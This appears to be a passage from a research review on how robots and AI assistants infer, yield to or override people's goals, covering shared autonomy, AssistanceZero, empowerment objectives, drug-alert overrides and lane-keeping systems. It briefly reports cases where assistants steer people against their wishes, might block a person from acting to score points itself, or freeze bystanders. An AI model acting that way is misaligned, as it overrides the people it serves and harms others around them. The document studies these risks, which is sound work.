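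*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) reports an online experiment in which 69 people responded to videos of the robot. Participants were significantly more likely to adapt to this robot than to one that had learned to follow their preference, and they rated its performance as no worse. They also trusted it more than a robot that always kept to the best plan, although the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports better team performance and comparable trust across carrying, navigation and shared-control tasks, compared with robots that only adapt to people.

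The yielding rule has an advantage over a list of possible preferences because the robot doesn't need to know why someone wants to turn the table their way. A person with a bad shoulder, or any other reason the designer never thought of, can get their way by holding out.

But α measures how readily people give way, which is different from whether they are right. The rule can therefore go wrong in two ways:

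| Why the person resists the robot's plan | If they give way | If they hold out |
|---|---|---|
| They don't know about the sensor | They get the better plan | They keep their mistake |
| They have a good reason | They lose what they wanted | They get what they wanted |

Suppose 80% of the people who resist are mistaken and the other 20% have a good reason. The robot yields to those who hold out and steers the rest. If 30% of the mistaken people and 90% of those with a good reason hold out, then 57% of the people the robot yields to are mistaken, and only about 3% of those it steers had a good reason. If both groups are equally likely to hold out, persistence doesn't help the robot tell them apart, so 80% of the people it yields to are mistaken and 20% of those it steers had a good reason.

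Another result from the study suggests that persistence depends partly on temperament. In a follow-up with 58 people, those who had not adapted in the table task were also less likely to adapt when they met a robot in a hallway. A reason for turning a table a certain way would not usually apply to a hallway, so some people may be less inclined to give way in general. If so, a compliant person with a good reason would give way to the robot more often than a stubborn person with a poor one.

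In an experiment with 43 people who repeated the table task, the robot's yielding also did not make people more open to guidance later. The researchers had expected people who got their way to trust the robot more and then be more willing to adapt.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) applies the rule to a robot that a person helps to control. To keep a "stubborn" person's trust, the robot complies with their preference. Keeping trust is a reason to yield whether or not the person is mistaken, and it may be a good one when little is at stake.

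The robot would learn more from a person's refusal if it first explained that its sensor has to face the door. Someone who understood this and still refused would be more likely to have a reason of their own. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) uses the same adaptability model for robots that can speak, which could give this explanation.

### Agents that infer a partner's strategy

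More recent agents try to identify what kind of partner they have and adapt to it. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* uses records of simulated games to train a program to predict players' next moves, then sorts the ways of playing into groups. The agent learns a good response to each group. During a game, it checks which group best predicts its partner's moves, but keeps some weight on every group so it can detect when the partner changes strategy.

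In a study with 119 people, this agent earned higher team scores than two rivals, and participants rated it above one of them for fluency and trust. But a group expected to choose tomatoes could include both people who like them and people who wrongly think they are quicker. The agent gives both the same response, the one that earned the most points in training. The researchers also note that it can adapt only to partners who behave much like those in its training data.

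In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) describe their agent as inferring a partner's intentions, which they define as 44 immediate aims, such as picking up an onion from the pile or dropping it in a pot. Knowing that a partner intends to pick up an onion helps the agent stay out of the way, but the agent still doesn't know why the partner wants it. Playing only with artificial partners, the agent matched or beat a single all-purpose agent in six of seven onion-only kitchens, and in all seven when players could see only part of the kitchen.

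The way Ni and colleagues group their practice partners also removes any difference in motive. They take two pairs of agents, A and B, and swap partners between them:

similarity = (total score of the two mixed pairs) / (total score of the two original pairs)

If A and B behave identically, swapping partners changes nothing and their similarity is 1. A player who likes tomatoes and a misinformed player who wants points would therefore be grouped together if they made the same moves. Ni and colleagues warn that a coarse list of intentions can fail to distinguish different strategies, but even a detailed list of immediate aims would not distinguish two people who follow the same strategy for different reasons.

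Neither method separates strategy from goal, and their tests did not require it. Researchers could test for this ability by pairing an agent with two simulated partners who make the same moves, only one of whom is misinformed, and checking whether the agent uses something like the informed-choice test to tell them apart.

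## Tests of robots that doubt or do without a guess at the person's goal

An agent that matches its partner to the nearest entry on a list of goals always finds a match, even if none of the entries is right. Some robots also check how good the match is and hold back when it is poor. Other robots add goals to the list during the task, show the person which goal they have guessed, or make no guess and try to keep the person's options open.

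### When no goal explains a push

The household robot described earlier has no goal that involves the table, so it can't work out why its owner keeps pushing its arm down. If it treats the rationality parameter β as fixed, it settles on whichever goal fits the pushes least badly. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β and the goal together. It holds a probability b(θ, β) for every combination of a goal θ and a value of β, and updates them all after each thing the person does:

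new b(θ, β) ∝ P(action | θ, β) × old b(θ, β)

The sign ∝ means the robot rescales the results so they add up to one. If a goal explains the person's actions well, its combinations with a high β become more probable. If it explains them badly, the actions look like noise under that goal, so its combinations with a low β become more probable instead.

When the most likely β is low under every goal the robot considers, the person's actions look careless. Bobu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the right goal is missing from the robot's list, though an agent could instead conclude that its partner plays badly. They call the estimated β the robot's situational confidence because it measures how well any goal the robot can represent explains what the person is doing.

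The kitchen where the trial-period detector failed is a good test. The onions and tomatoes swap places at random, the player always takes tomatoes, and the agent can represent only a preference for short walks or for long ones. Suppose that β is either 0 or 2 and that all four combinations of preference and β start out equally likely. The tomatoes are nearer on five of ten trips.

| Goal and β | At the start | After ten short walks | After ten tomatoes |
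|---|---|---|---|
| Short walks, β = 2 | 25% | 99% | 1% |
| Short walks, β = 0 | 25% | under 1% | 49% |
| Long walks, β = 2 | 25% | 0% | 1% |
| Long walks, β = 0 | 25% | under 1% | 49% |

After ten short walks, the agent is convinced that the player wants short walks and chooses carefully. After ten tomatoes, it is 99% sure that β is 0 and still considers the two goals equally likely. The trial-period detector missed the problem because it checked each order separately.

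A low β also stops the robot from learning much. If the two goals start out equally likely and the player takes one short walk, the probability that the player likes short walks rises to 88% when β is 2 and to 62% when β is 0.5. When β is 0, it stays at 50%.

The full update is too slow for a robot that has to react while someone is pushing it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use a shortcut. The robot works out how the push changed the features it knows about, such as the height of the cup, and then finds the weakest push that would have made the same change:

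estimated β = k / (2 × (strength of the push² − strength of the weakest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions a push can have. Suppose k is 2 and the robot knows only about height. Someone who wants the cup lower presses almost straight down with a strength of 1.1, when 1 would have been enough, so the estimated β is 4.8. Someone who wants the arm away from their body shoves it mostly sideways with a strength of 3, incidentally pushing it down with a strength of 1, so the estimated β is 0.125.

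The robot uses recorded pushes by people whose aims the researchers had set to turn this estimate into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows. It then learns roughly in proportion to that probability. Suppose the probability is 90% for the press and 10% for the shove. A robot that trusted every push might raise the importance of staying low by 0.5 after each, and would start carrying cups low for someone who only wanted more room. This robot would instead raise it by about 0.45 after the press and 0.05 after the shove.

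### Experiments with a robot arm

Twelve people tested the method by correcting a real robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks the researchers had removed the relevant feature from the robot's model. Each person worked with both a robot that estimated β and one that trusted every push.

When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β stayed significantly closer to the path the person was trying to teach (p = 0.001), and its estimate of the goal shifted less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, the two robots did not differ significantly, so the extra doubt did no detectable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β, such as changes they had to undo (p = 0.0046). Without the feature, however, that robot still had no means of learning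 the right thing, and participants did not rate it significantly higher for understanding the task or for doing it their way.

The researchers chose the goals and showed participants the path to teach. This let the researchers measure the robot's errors exactly, but no participant pushed the robot for reasons of their own.

In a separate study, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide the arm by hand as it moved a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot confident of the right goal. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own clothes, which the robot could not represent, its confidence was low under every goal, as the researchers had hoped.

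The researchers then changed the starting position. Some of the paths that protected people's clothes then also stayed well clear of the laptop, and each such path made the robot confident that the person was protecting the laptop. Other people's paths ignored the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again. A kitchen agent would make the same mistake if the tomatoes were always at the end of the longer walk, because it could explain every choice of tomatoes as a liking for walking.

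Bobu and colleagues regard this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. The more goals a robot can represent, the more likely it is that some wrong goal roughly fits what the person does. The robot then treats the mismatch as slight noise and doesn't notice that the person's real goal is missing from its options. It takes plentiful and varied evidence to expose the problem. In the simulations of disobedient robots, by contrast, extra features did no lasting harm. A designer who adds features to be safe should therefore expect the robot to take longer to notice that one is still missing.

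The method also cannot distinguish between a missing goal and a wrong model of how people act. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, the ideal path under the robot's model went straight down to the tabletop and then along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them. A single demonstration could therefore leave the robot with low confidence in a goal that was already on its list, although all 12 demonstrations together made the goal clear.

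### Asking the person

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification once the most likely β falls below a set threshold for every goal. A robot carrying out a task near someone could instead discard corrections it can't explain and continue. The researchers tested robots that learn less from such corrections, but they didn't test robots that ask for clarification.

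A steering agent's low confidence protects its partner only if the agent then stops steering. If it discards what it can't explain and carries on, it will keep standing in front of the tomatoes while its partner tries to get past.

A question takes some of the player's time and attention, so the agent should ask only when the answer is worth more than that. In the off-switch example, adding the onion without asking was worth 0.6 to the player on average, and a reliable answer raised this to 0.8, so asking is worthwhile there if the time and attention it takes are worth less than 0.2 to the player.

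The agent also has to ask the right question. Both players would answer yes to "Do you want tomatoes?", but their answers to "Which soup is quicker?" would differ, for the same reason that the informed-choice test separates them. An answer is useful only to an agent that can represent it. If the player says that they like tomatoes, and the agent's goals all concern distance, the agent can at best stand aside.

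Training can also discourage an assistant from asking questions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of individual replies gives them little reason to ask a question that would help only later in the conversation. They propose training over whole conversations in which the assistant starts out unsure of the user's task, so that a useful question is rewarded through the better help that follows. They have tested the underlying idea in a building game but have not yet built such a chatbot.

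### Assistance that pulls toward the wrong goal

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine control the same device together. Someone with limited movement might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the machine guesses what they are reaching for and helps with the fine motion. A common design blends the two commands:

motion = α × machine's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The machine chooses its command to suit the most likely goal on its list. If the person wants something that isn't on the list, the machine still steers toward something that is. If α is 0.6 and the person pushes left at full speed while the machine pulls right at full speed, the arm moves right at a fifth of full speed. The person can only wait for the machine to change its guess.

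That wait can be long. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) studied a well-known design in which the machine alone moves the arm and uses the person's commands only as evidence about their goal. They treated the machine as a device the person has to operate, and asked what the person could get it to do. Their analysis is mathematical, with no new user study.

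The machine in this design adds up evidence without limit. For example, if each second of pushing toward a cup adds 2 to the natural logarithm of the odds that the person wants the cup rather than a plate, the total after ten seconds is 20, or odds of nearly 500 million to one. A person who then changes their mind has to push toward the plate for another ten seconds just to bring the odds back to even. The effort needed to change the machine's guess is proportional to the effort already spent on the old goal.

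Aronson and Short propose that the machine multiply the old total by a number k, between 0 and 1, before adding new evidence. With k at 0.8, the total in this example cannot exceed 10, and the person can overturn it within four seconds, no matter how long they had been going for the cup. Aronson and Short leave it to later studies to test whether users benefit.

Forgetting old evidence doesn't help someone whose goal was never on the machine's list. Aronson and Short show that the machine never takes an action if another action would be better for every listed goal. Suppose the list contains only onions and plates, both to the right, and the player wants tomatoes from the left. Stepping left is worse than stepping right for both listed goals, so the machine won't step left however the player moves the joystick.

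Aronson and Short report that users in their earlier study explored how the assistance behaved and changed their commands to get what they wanted. Their analysis explains one of these tactics, in which a user can make the arm stop between two goals by balancing the evidence for each. Such a user's commands are a poor record of what they want, since they may push toward the plate only to stop the arm from pulling them toward the cup.

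### Goals that a language model proposes during the task

A machine can avoid relying on a fixed list of goals by generating them as it goes. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly reads a description of the scene and suggests what the person might want next, such as opening the oven or picking up the sponge. The system groups suggestions that mean the same thing. It stops collecting suggestions when at most 5% of them are goals that came up only once, and it drops those goals. It gives each remaining goal a starting probability based on how often the language model suggested it, then compares the person's joystick movements with the motion each goal would require.

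Three other features limit the harm from a wrong guess. If the person's commands point away from the motion for every goal, the robot hands back full control, and the language model takes the rejected goals into account in its next suggestions. The system caps the probability of any goal at 95%, so the robot can change its guess quickly. The robot helps only when it is more than 80% sure, and α is then 0.1, so even if it pulls in exactly the wrong direction, the person still moves at 80% of full speed.

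Twelve people used the system for tabletop tasks and compared it with three alternatives, including steering the arm with no help. Tasks took about as long with the new system as with no help, but people spent less of that time working the joystick. When the robot started with no skills for a task, it learned from the person's steering, and everyone succeeded by the third attempt. Eleven of the 12 preferred the new system. Participants complained that one alternative "often resisted their inputs" and that another "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

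The researchers chose ordinary tasks involving the objects on the table, which a language model can guess easily. The method is less likely to suggest an unusual goal, and discards it if it comes up only once. A person with such a goal would then depend on the robot detecting that no listed goal fits, which works only if the person's movements don't happen to point toward one that is listed.

### Motion that shows the robot's guess

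A person can correct a wrong guess sooner if they can see it. When two objects lie in almost the same direction, the shortest path toward one of them looks like the shortest path toward the other. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, had the robot choose motions that make its guess clear, by maximizing

λ × clarity + progress toward the guessed goal

Clarity compares how likely a person would be to make that motion if they wanted the guessed goal with how likely they would be if they wanted the alternative most easily confused with it. The number λ sets how much clarity matters. This robot's motion reveals its guess at the person's goal, whereas the motion of Nakahashi and Yamada's implicit agent revealed its own target.

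In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which of two goals the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With clearer motion, they were right 96% or 99% of the time, depending on λ, though some people found the clearest motion too assertive.

Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes. Clearer motion reduced the effort they put into the controls by 27%, apparently because they could see that the robot had identified the box they wanted, so they let it finish. Reaching took 12% longer because the arm no longer followed the shortest path. People rated the robot's behaviour 8.3 out of 10 for intuitiveness, up from 5.1.

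These experiments did not test confident wrong guesses. Liu and colleagues warn that such a guess could be easier to notice and harder to ignore, because their robot also takes more control as it becomes more confident. It takes over completely when the person lets go of the controls. Both objects were on the robot's list of possible goals. Someone who wanted a third object would see more quickly that the robot had misunderstood, but would still have no way to tell it what they wanted.

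### AssistanceZero and an enormous set of goals

One remedy for the problems caused by a short list of goals is to make the list enormous. Assistance games, in which a machine and a person share a reward that only the person knows, had mostly involved about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In a version of Minecraft, a player tries to build a particular house, and the assistant helps without having seen the plan. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

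The researchers first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which failed. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. They then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant might learn to prevent the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

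AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which kind of block the player wants at each position and what the player will do next. The assistant then searches through sequences of moves, as a chess program does, using these predictions to estimate where each would lead. To create a simulated player for training, the researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, trained a program to imitate them, and combined it with planning so that it built at about the same speed as a person.

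With a simulated player based on imitation alone, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158. The researchers also tested it with real people, who each built the same house under several conditions. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

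Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks itself, because the player's correction had changed its estimate of the whole plan. An assistant working toward a fixed design would have put the removed blocks back.

The assistant could assume that a removed block was a correction because the players saw the plan as a transparent overlay on the game and had agreed to follow it. A player who misread the plan would have misled the assistant. The assistant can also understand less than the size of its goal set suggests. The set includes an astronomical number of houses, but it doesn't include a player's wish to build slowly, do the roof alone, or try out a design and knock it down.

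### Helping without guessing a goal

A person with many options can pursue whatever goal they have, so an agent might help by protecting those options and never guess the goal at all. The usual measure of such options is empowerment, which captures how much a person's actions affect which future states come about. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an agent to maximize

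E = average of Σ γ^t × I(person's action at time t; later state | current state)

The mutual information I measures how much knowing the person's action tells an observer about what will happen later. Suppose a player turns left or right equally often. If left leads to the tomatoes and right to the onions, knowing the turn answers one yes-or-no question about the future, so I is 1 bit. If the agent blocks the way so that the player reaches the onions either way, I is 0. An agent with this objective therefore has a reason to keep the aisles clear. The discount factor γ determines how much weight the agent gives to the person's later choices.

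Myers and colleagues measure the influence people have given how they actually behave, rather than the most they could have. This is easier to estimate, but it oddly assigns little influence to people who nearly always make the same choice. A player who takes tomatoes 88% of the time has at most 0.53 bits of influence at that choice, however clear the aisles are. A player who always takes tomatoes has none, so an agent that learned only from this player would measure no loss of influence from blocking the tomatoes.

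The paper also proves a link between empowerment and reward. If J is the average reward that the person earns across all the goals they might have, then for γ close enough to 1,

J ≥ (2.718 / β) × √E

Raising E therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward. The proof assumes that the person is noisily rational, that every state can be reached from the start, and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption makes a wish to stand in a particular corner as likely as a wish for soup, whereas real people's goals are far from evenly spread. The bound also applies only to the average, so one person's reward may fall even as the average rises.

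The researchers tested the agent in a grid where it could move obstacles for a simulated person. It did about as well as an earlier empowerment method with two obstacles, and much better with five or more. They also tested it in Overcooked with a program that imitates human play. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | New empowerment agent | Agent that infers the reward | Earlier empowerment agent | Random agent |
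|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new agent did best in all three kitchens. The random agent beat the earlier empowerment agent in all three and the reward-inferring agent in one, and it almost matched the reward-inferring agent in another, so trying to help can evidently be worse than moving at random. In the Coordination Ring, the new agent waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a second pot was nearly full. An agent guided by the team score would probably have finished filling the second pot.

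Myers and colleagues did not test the agent with real people. They also describe a more basic risk, which is that an agent valuing options for their own sake might work against the many goals that involve giving some up. A couple with a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop couples from having children. In the kitchen, a player who adds a third tomato to a pot gives up every other use of that pot, so such an agent might try to delay the soup.

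### One person's options at another's expense

Space in a kitchen is limited, so clearing one person's way can block someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander in small grids with movable boxes. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind took the bystander into account. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts and shows how often the bystander ended up with less influence than if the assistant had acted at random.

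| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that inferred the user's goal harmed bystanders at least as often as empowerment assistants did, so the side effect is not unique to empowerment. The difference was statistically significant for the two most capable kinds of assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them.

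Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner. In another, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then, unable to pull them back, stood on the goal for the rest of the game.

The researchers also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one significantly increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. The bystanders were simple programs that did not adapt, so these rates are weak evidence of how often real bystanders would lose out. The results do show, however, that the conflict arises without any intent to harm.

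Adding up two people's empowerment also lets a large gain for one outweigh a loss for the other. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different total. They first measure each person's power by the goals that person could attain:

power of one person = log₂ Σ C²

C is the probability that the person would attain a particular goal if they had it, discounted for delay, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. Squaring C favours reliable options. Two goals that the person can certainly attain give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits. The exponent could be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice.

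They then combine the people so that those with little power count for most:

power of the group = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person)

The number ξ controls how strongly the agent avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, two cooks with 2 bits each have a group power of 1. If the agent rearranges the kitchen so that one cook has 4 bits and the other has 0, their total is unchanged, but the group's power falls to about −0.09. No further gain for the stronger cook could bring the group's power above 0 while the other cook stays at 0 bits.

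Heitzig and Potham argue that an agent with this objective would also communicate well, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. Their argument is so far theoretical, and they leave experiments to a companion paper. The agent needs a model of how people would behave if they had each possible goal, though it doesn't need to know what anyone currently wants. It therefore still relies on assumptions about how people turn their wants into actions, and those assumptions cause much of the trouble with inferring goals.

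### The tomato cook under each method

None of these studies included a partner like the tomato cook, but the way each method works suggests how it would handle one. In the table, the agent is assumed to start with no way to represent a liking for tomatoes, unless the method supplies one.

| Method | Player likes tomatoes | Player wrongly thinks tomatoes are quicker | Player can't reach the onions |
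|---|---|---|---|
| Situational confidence | Learns little from the tomatoes | Learns little from the tomatoes | Learns little from the tomatoes |
| Asking which soup is quicker | Finds no mistake | Finds the mistake | Finds no mistake |
| Shared autonomy with a fixed list | Pulls toward onions | Pulls toward onions, which helps | Pulls toward onions the player can't reach |
| Goals from a language model | Helps fetch tomatoes | Helps fetch tomatoes | Helps fetch tomatoes |
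| Motion that shows the guess | Player sees the misreading and objects | Player objects, though the onions would help | Player sees that an onion is coming |
| AssistanceZero, trained with tomato-lovers | Brings tomatoes | Brings tomatoes | Brings tomatoes |
| Empowerment | Keeps both within reach | Keeps both within reach | Moves onions within reach |
| Heitzig and Potham's objective | Keeps both within reach | Has a reason to explain the recipes | Moves onions within reach |

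AssistanceZero could in principle do better than its row suggests. It could learn to allow for false beliefs if its simulated players included misinformed ones and the designers recorded what those players really wanted. It could still tell a misinformed player from one who loves tomatoes only if the two behaved differently.

The empowerment methods do best with the player who can't reach the onions, whom most inference methods misread. Moving the onions closer helps this player and barely hinders the tomato-lover, and the agent can do it without knowing which of them it is working with.

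Heitzig and Potham's objective goes further because it measures what people could attain given what they know. A player who has the recipes wrong is bad at earning points, whether or not they want to earn them. Explaining the recipes raises their chance of earning points, so the agent has a reason to explain before it knows why the player keeps fetching tomatoes.

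## Records of deployed systems that correct people

Hospitals and carmakers already use systems that correct people, on a far larger scale than any kitchen experiment. A hospital's prescribing software interrupts a doctor whose order breaks a safety rule, and many new cars turn the wheel slightly when a driver drifts out of the lane. The designers of these systems have decided in advance what counts as a good choice, although the systems have no team score to maximize. Doctors and drivers have their own reasons for what they do, and researchers have sometimes investigated those reasons afterward.

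### Doctors who dismiss drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against a list of rules and shows an alert if it finds a problem, such as an interaction with another drug the patient takes. The doctor can change the order, or dismiss the alert and go ahead. Hospital researchers call a dismissal an "override", which is the reverse of an agent overriding a person.

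*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of these dismissals. Clinicians dismissed between 46% and 96% of alerts, depending on the study. In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians judged whether the dismissals were justified. The table shows the share they considered justified in three studies.

| What the alert warned about | Outpatient clinics | Teaching hospital | Intensive care |
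|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 83% |
| Two drugs that interact | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| A duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | – |
| The patient's kidney function | 12% | – | 87.5% |
| The dose | – | – | 44% |

Reviewers in all three settings accepted most dismissals of allergy alerts, but they disagreed widely about dismissals of alerts for interactions and kidney function. Some of the difference is probably real, since hospitals show different alerts and intensive care staff watch their patients more closely. Some may come from the reviewers' standards. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.97, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But each team had settled its criteria beforehand, so the agreement shows only that its members applied the same standard. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argued that people generally agree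 on what counts as a mistake because they share assumptions.

Even the result for allergies doesn't hold everywhere. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals dismissed 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. Reviewers examined 307 alerts and most often thought clinicians had been wrong to dismiss the ones about allergies.

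*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 clinicians who most often dismissed drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had recorded 24,849 of these alerts over three years. The researchers reviewed eight dismissals by each clinician and, even in this group, judged 68% of them justified. The other dismissals exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

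Unjustified dismissals of alerts harm patients. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for such harm, and all five found more adverse drug effects. Software that deferred whenever a doctor disagreed would therefore let serious mistakes through.

Clinicians in the Harvard practices accepted 40% of their alerts, about 9,900, and the reviewers sampled none of these. Any case in which a doctor gave up a drug the patient needed because of an alert would be among them. Poly and colleagues also selected only studies of dismissed alerts. This research can therefore show how often doctors were right to dismiss an alert, but not how often they accepted one they should have dismissed.

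### Patient facts missing from the rule

Software that checks prescriptions can flag a sound decision as an error when its rule leaves out a fact about the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) had pharmacists at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany check 647 alerts, most of which the software had rated severe. The pharmacists found that 535 were medically correct, but only 105 of those mattered for the patient.

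For example, the software warned that candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium to a dangerous level. The warning is correct, but the pharmacists considered it irrelevant if a blood test showed normal potassium. A doctor who had seen that test result and prescribed both drugs had made a reasonable choice. The software still flagged the prescription as a possible error because its rule checked only for the pair of drugs, not the test result.

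The pharmacists also made 244 recommendations during ward rounds and reviews, 158 of them without a prompt from the software. Doctors accepted 92% of the 244, so they were evidently willing to take correction from someone who knew the patient.

Drug allergy alerts often don't account for the patient having already taken the drug. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) studied 101,492 allergy alerts from one year at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Clinicians dismissed 98.9% of them. Fewer than one alert in ten was for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

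Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts. They assume that patients who had received a drug tolerated it, which someone would need to check. If they are right, an agent that learned from this log without knowing about earlier doses would wrongly conclude that doctors hardly care about allergies. This is the same error made by the agent that could not represent a liking for tomatoes.

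Clinicians did not necessarily have a good reason for every dismissal, either. They dismissed 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before, 98.8% when there was no record of this, and 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. A dismissal is therefore almost no evidence of whether the clinician knew something that the software didn't.

Masud and colleagues think habit may explain some of this. Physicians told them that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason from the menu, such as the default. In the Saudi hospitals, the log contained no reason for 38% of alerts. An agent that took the recorded reasons at face value would often be wrong about the doctors' actual reasons.

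Interviews can uncover reasons that logs don't record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician describes opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and getting an alert about resuscitation, which was not a priority at that moment. The clinician might well have agreed with the alert an hour later. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against assuming that people who dismiss an alert weren't paying attention, because they may know of an exception or be busy with something else.

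One remedy is to give the software the missing facts. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* describes a prototype that accounts for earlier tolerance and that outperformed fixed rules on synthetic patients.

Hospitals can also make an alert harder to dismiss. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a trial of an alert that came close to blocking doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that interacts with it. The researchers recorded a "desired response" if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the near-blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

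The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had gone without a drug when they needed it, though none were harmed. Under the trial's main measure, a doctor giving up a necessary order counted as the desired response. The researchers needed a separate record of patient outcomes to see that the alert could deter doctors from necessary orders.

### Drivers who cross the line on purpose

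Drivers leave their lane by accident when tired or distracted, but also on purpose, for instance to pass another vehicle, as the Mack-Blackwell Rural Transportation Center (2008) noted in a study of heavy trucks. A lane-keeping system has to distinguish the two within about a second.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) says that a car should correct the driver's path only when the driver is leaving the lane unintentionally. Drivers may legally cross dashed lines, and the regulation acknowledges that current technology has particular difficulty judging whether they mean to. It therefore requires only a warning at dashed lines. Its stated reason is that needless corrections might lead drivers to switch the system off and lose its protection when they drift by accident.

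A turn signal is the clearest sign that a driver intends to change lanes. The regulation lets manufacturers decide which other signs to use, provided they document the method. Inspectors check that the system won't mistake a drift for a deliberate manoeuvre. The regulation sets only a general aim for the opposite mistake, which is to minimize warnings and interventions when the driver means to cross the line.

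A driver can also override a steering correction by holding the wheel. Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* quotes an approval test in which the force needed to resist a correction may not exceed 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. The car can yield without identifying the driver's reason, like the robot that yielded when its partner kept turning the table the other way.

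When a driver doesn't signal, the car has to judge from their steering whether they mean to change lanes. Chen, Gabler and Sherony point out that no single threshold suits every driver, because normal driving varies from person to person. Their method learns each driver's usual behaviour within a lane and looks for deviations from it. The angle at which the car crosses the line also helps. In *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, Ali, Terranova and colleagues used an algorithm to find about 3 million lane changes and 0.3 million lane departures in recordings of everyday driving. Most departures crossed the line at less than two degrees, while lane changes typically had larger angles.

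Deliberate crossings were ten times as common as departures, which makes the car's task harder. Across these recordings, a car that caught every departure and recognized 95% of lane changes as deliberate would correct 300,000 departures and 150,000 lane changes, so one correction in three would be needless.

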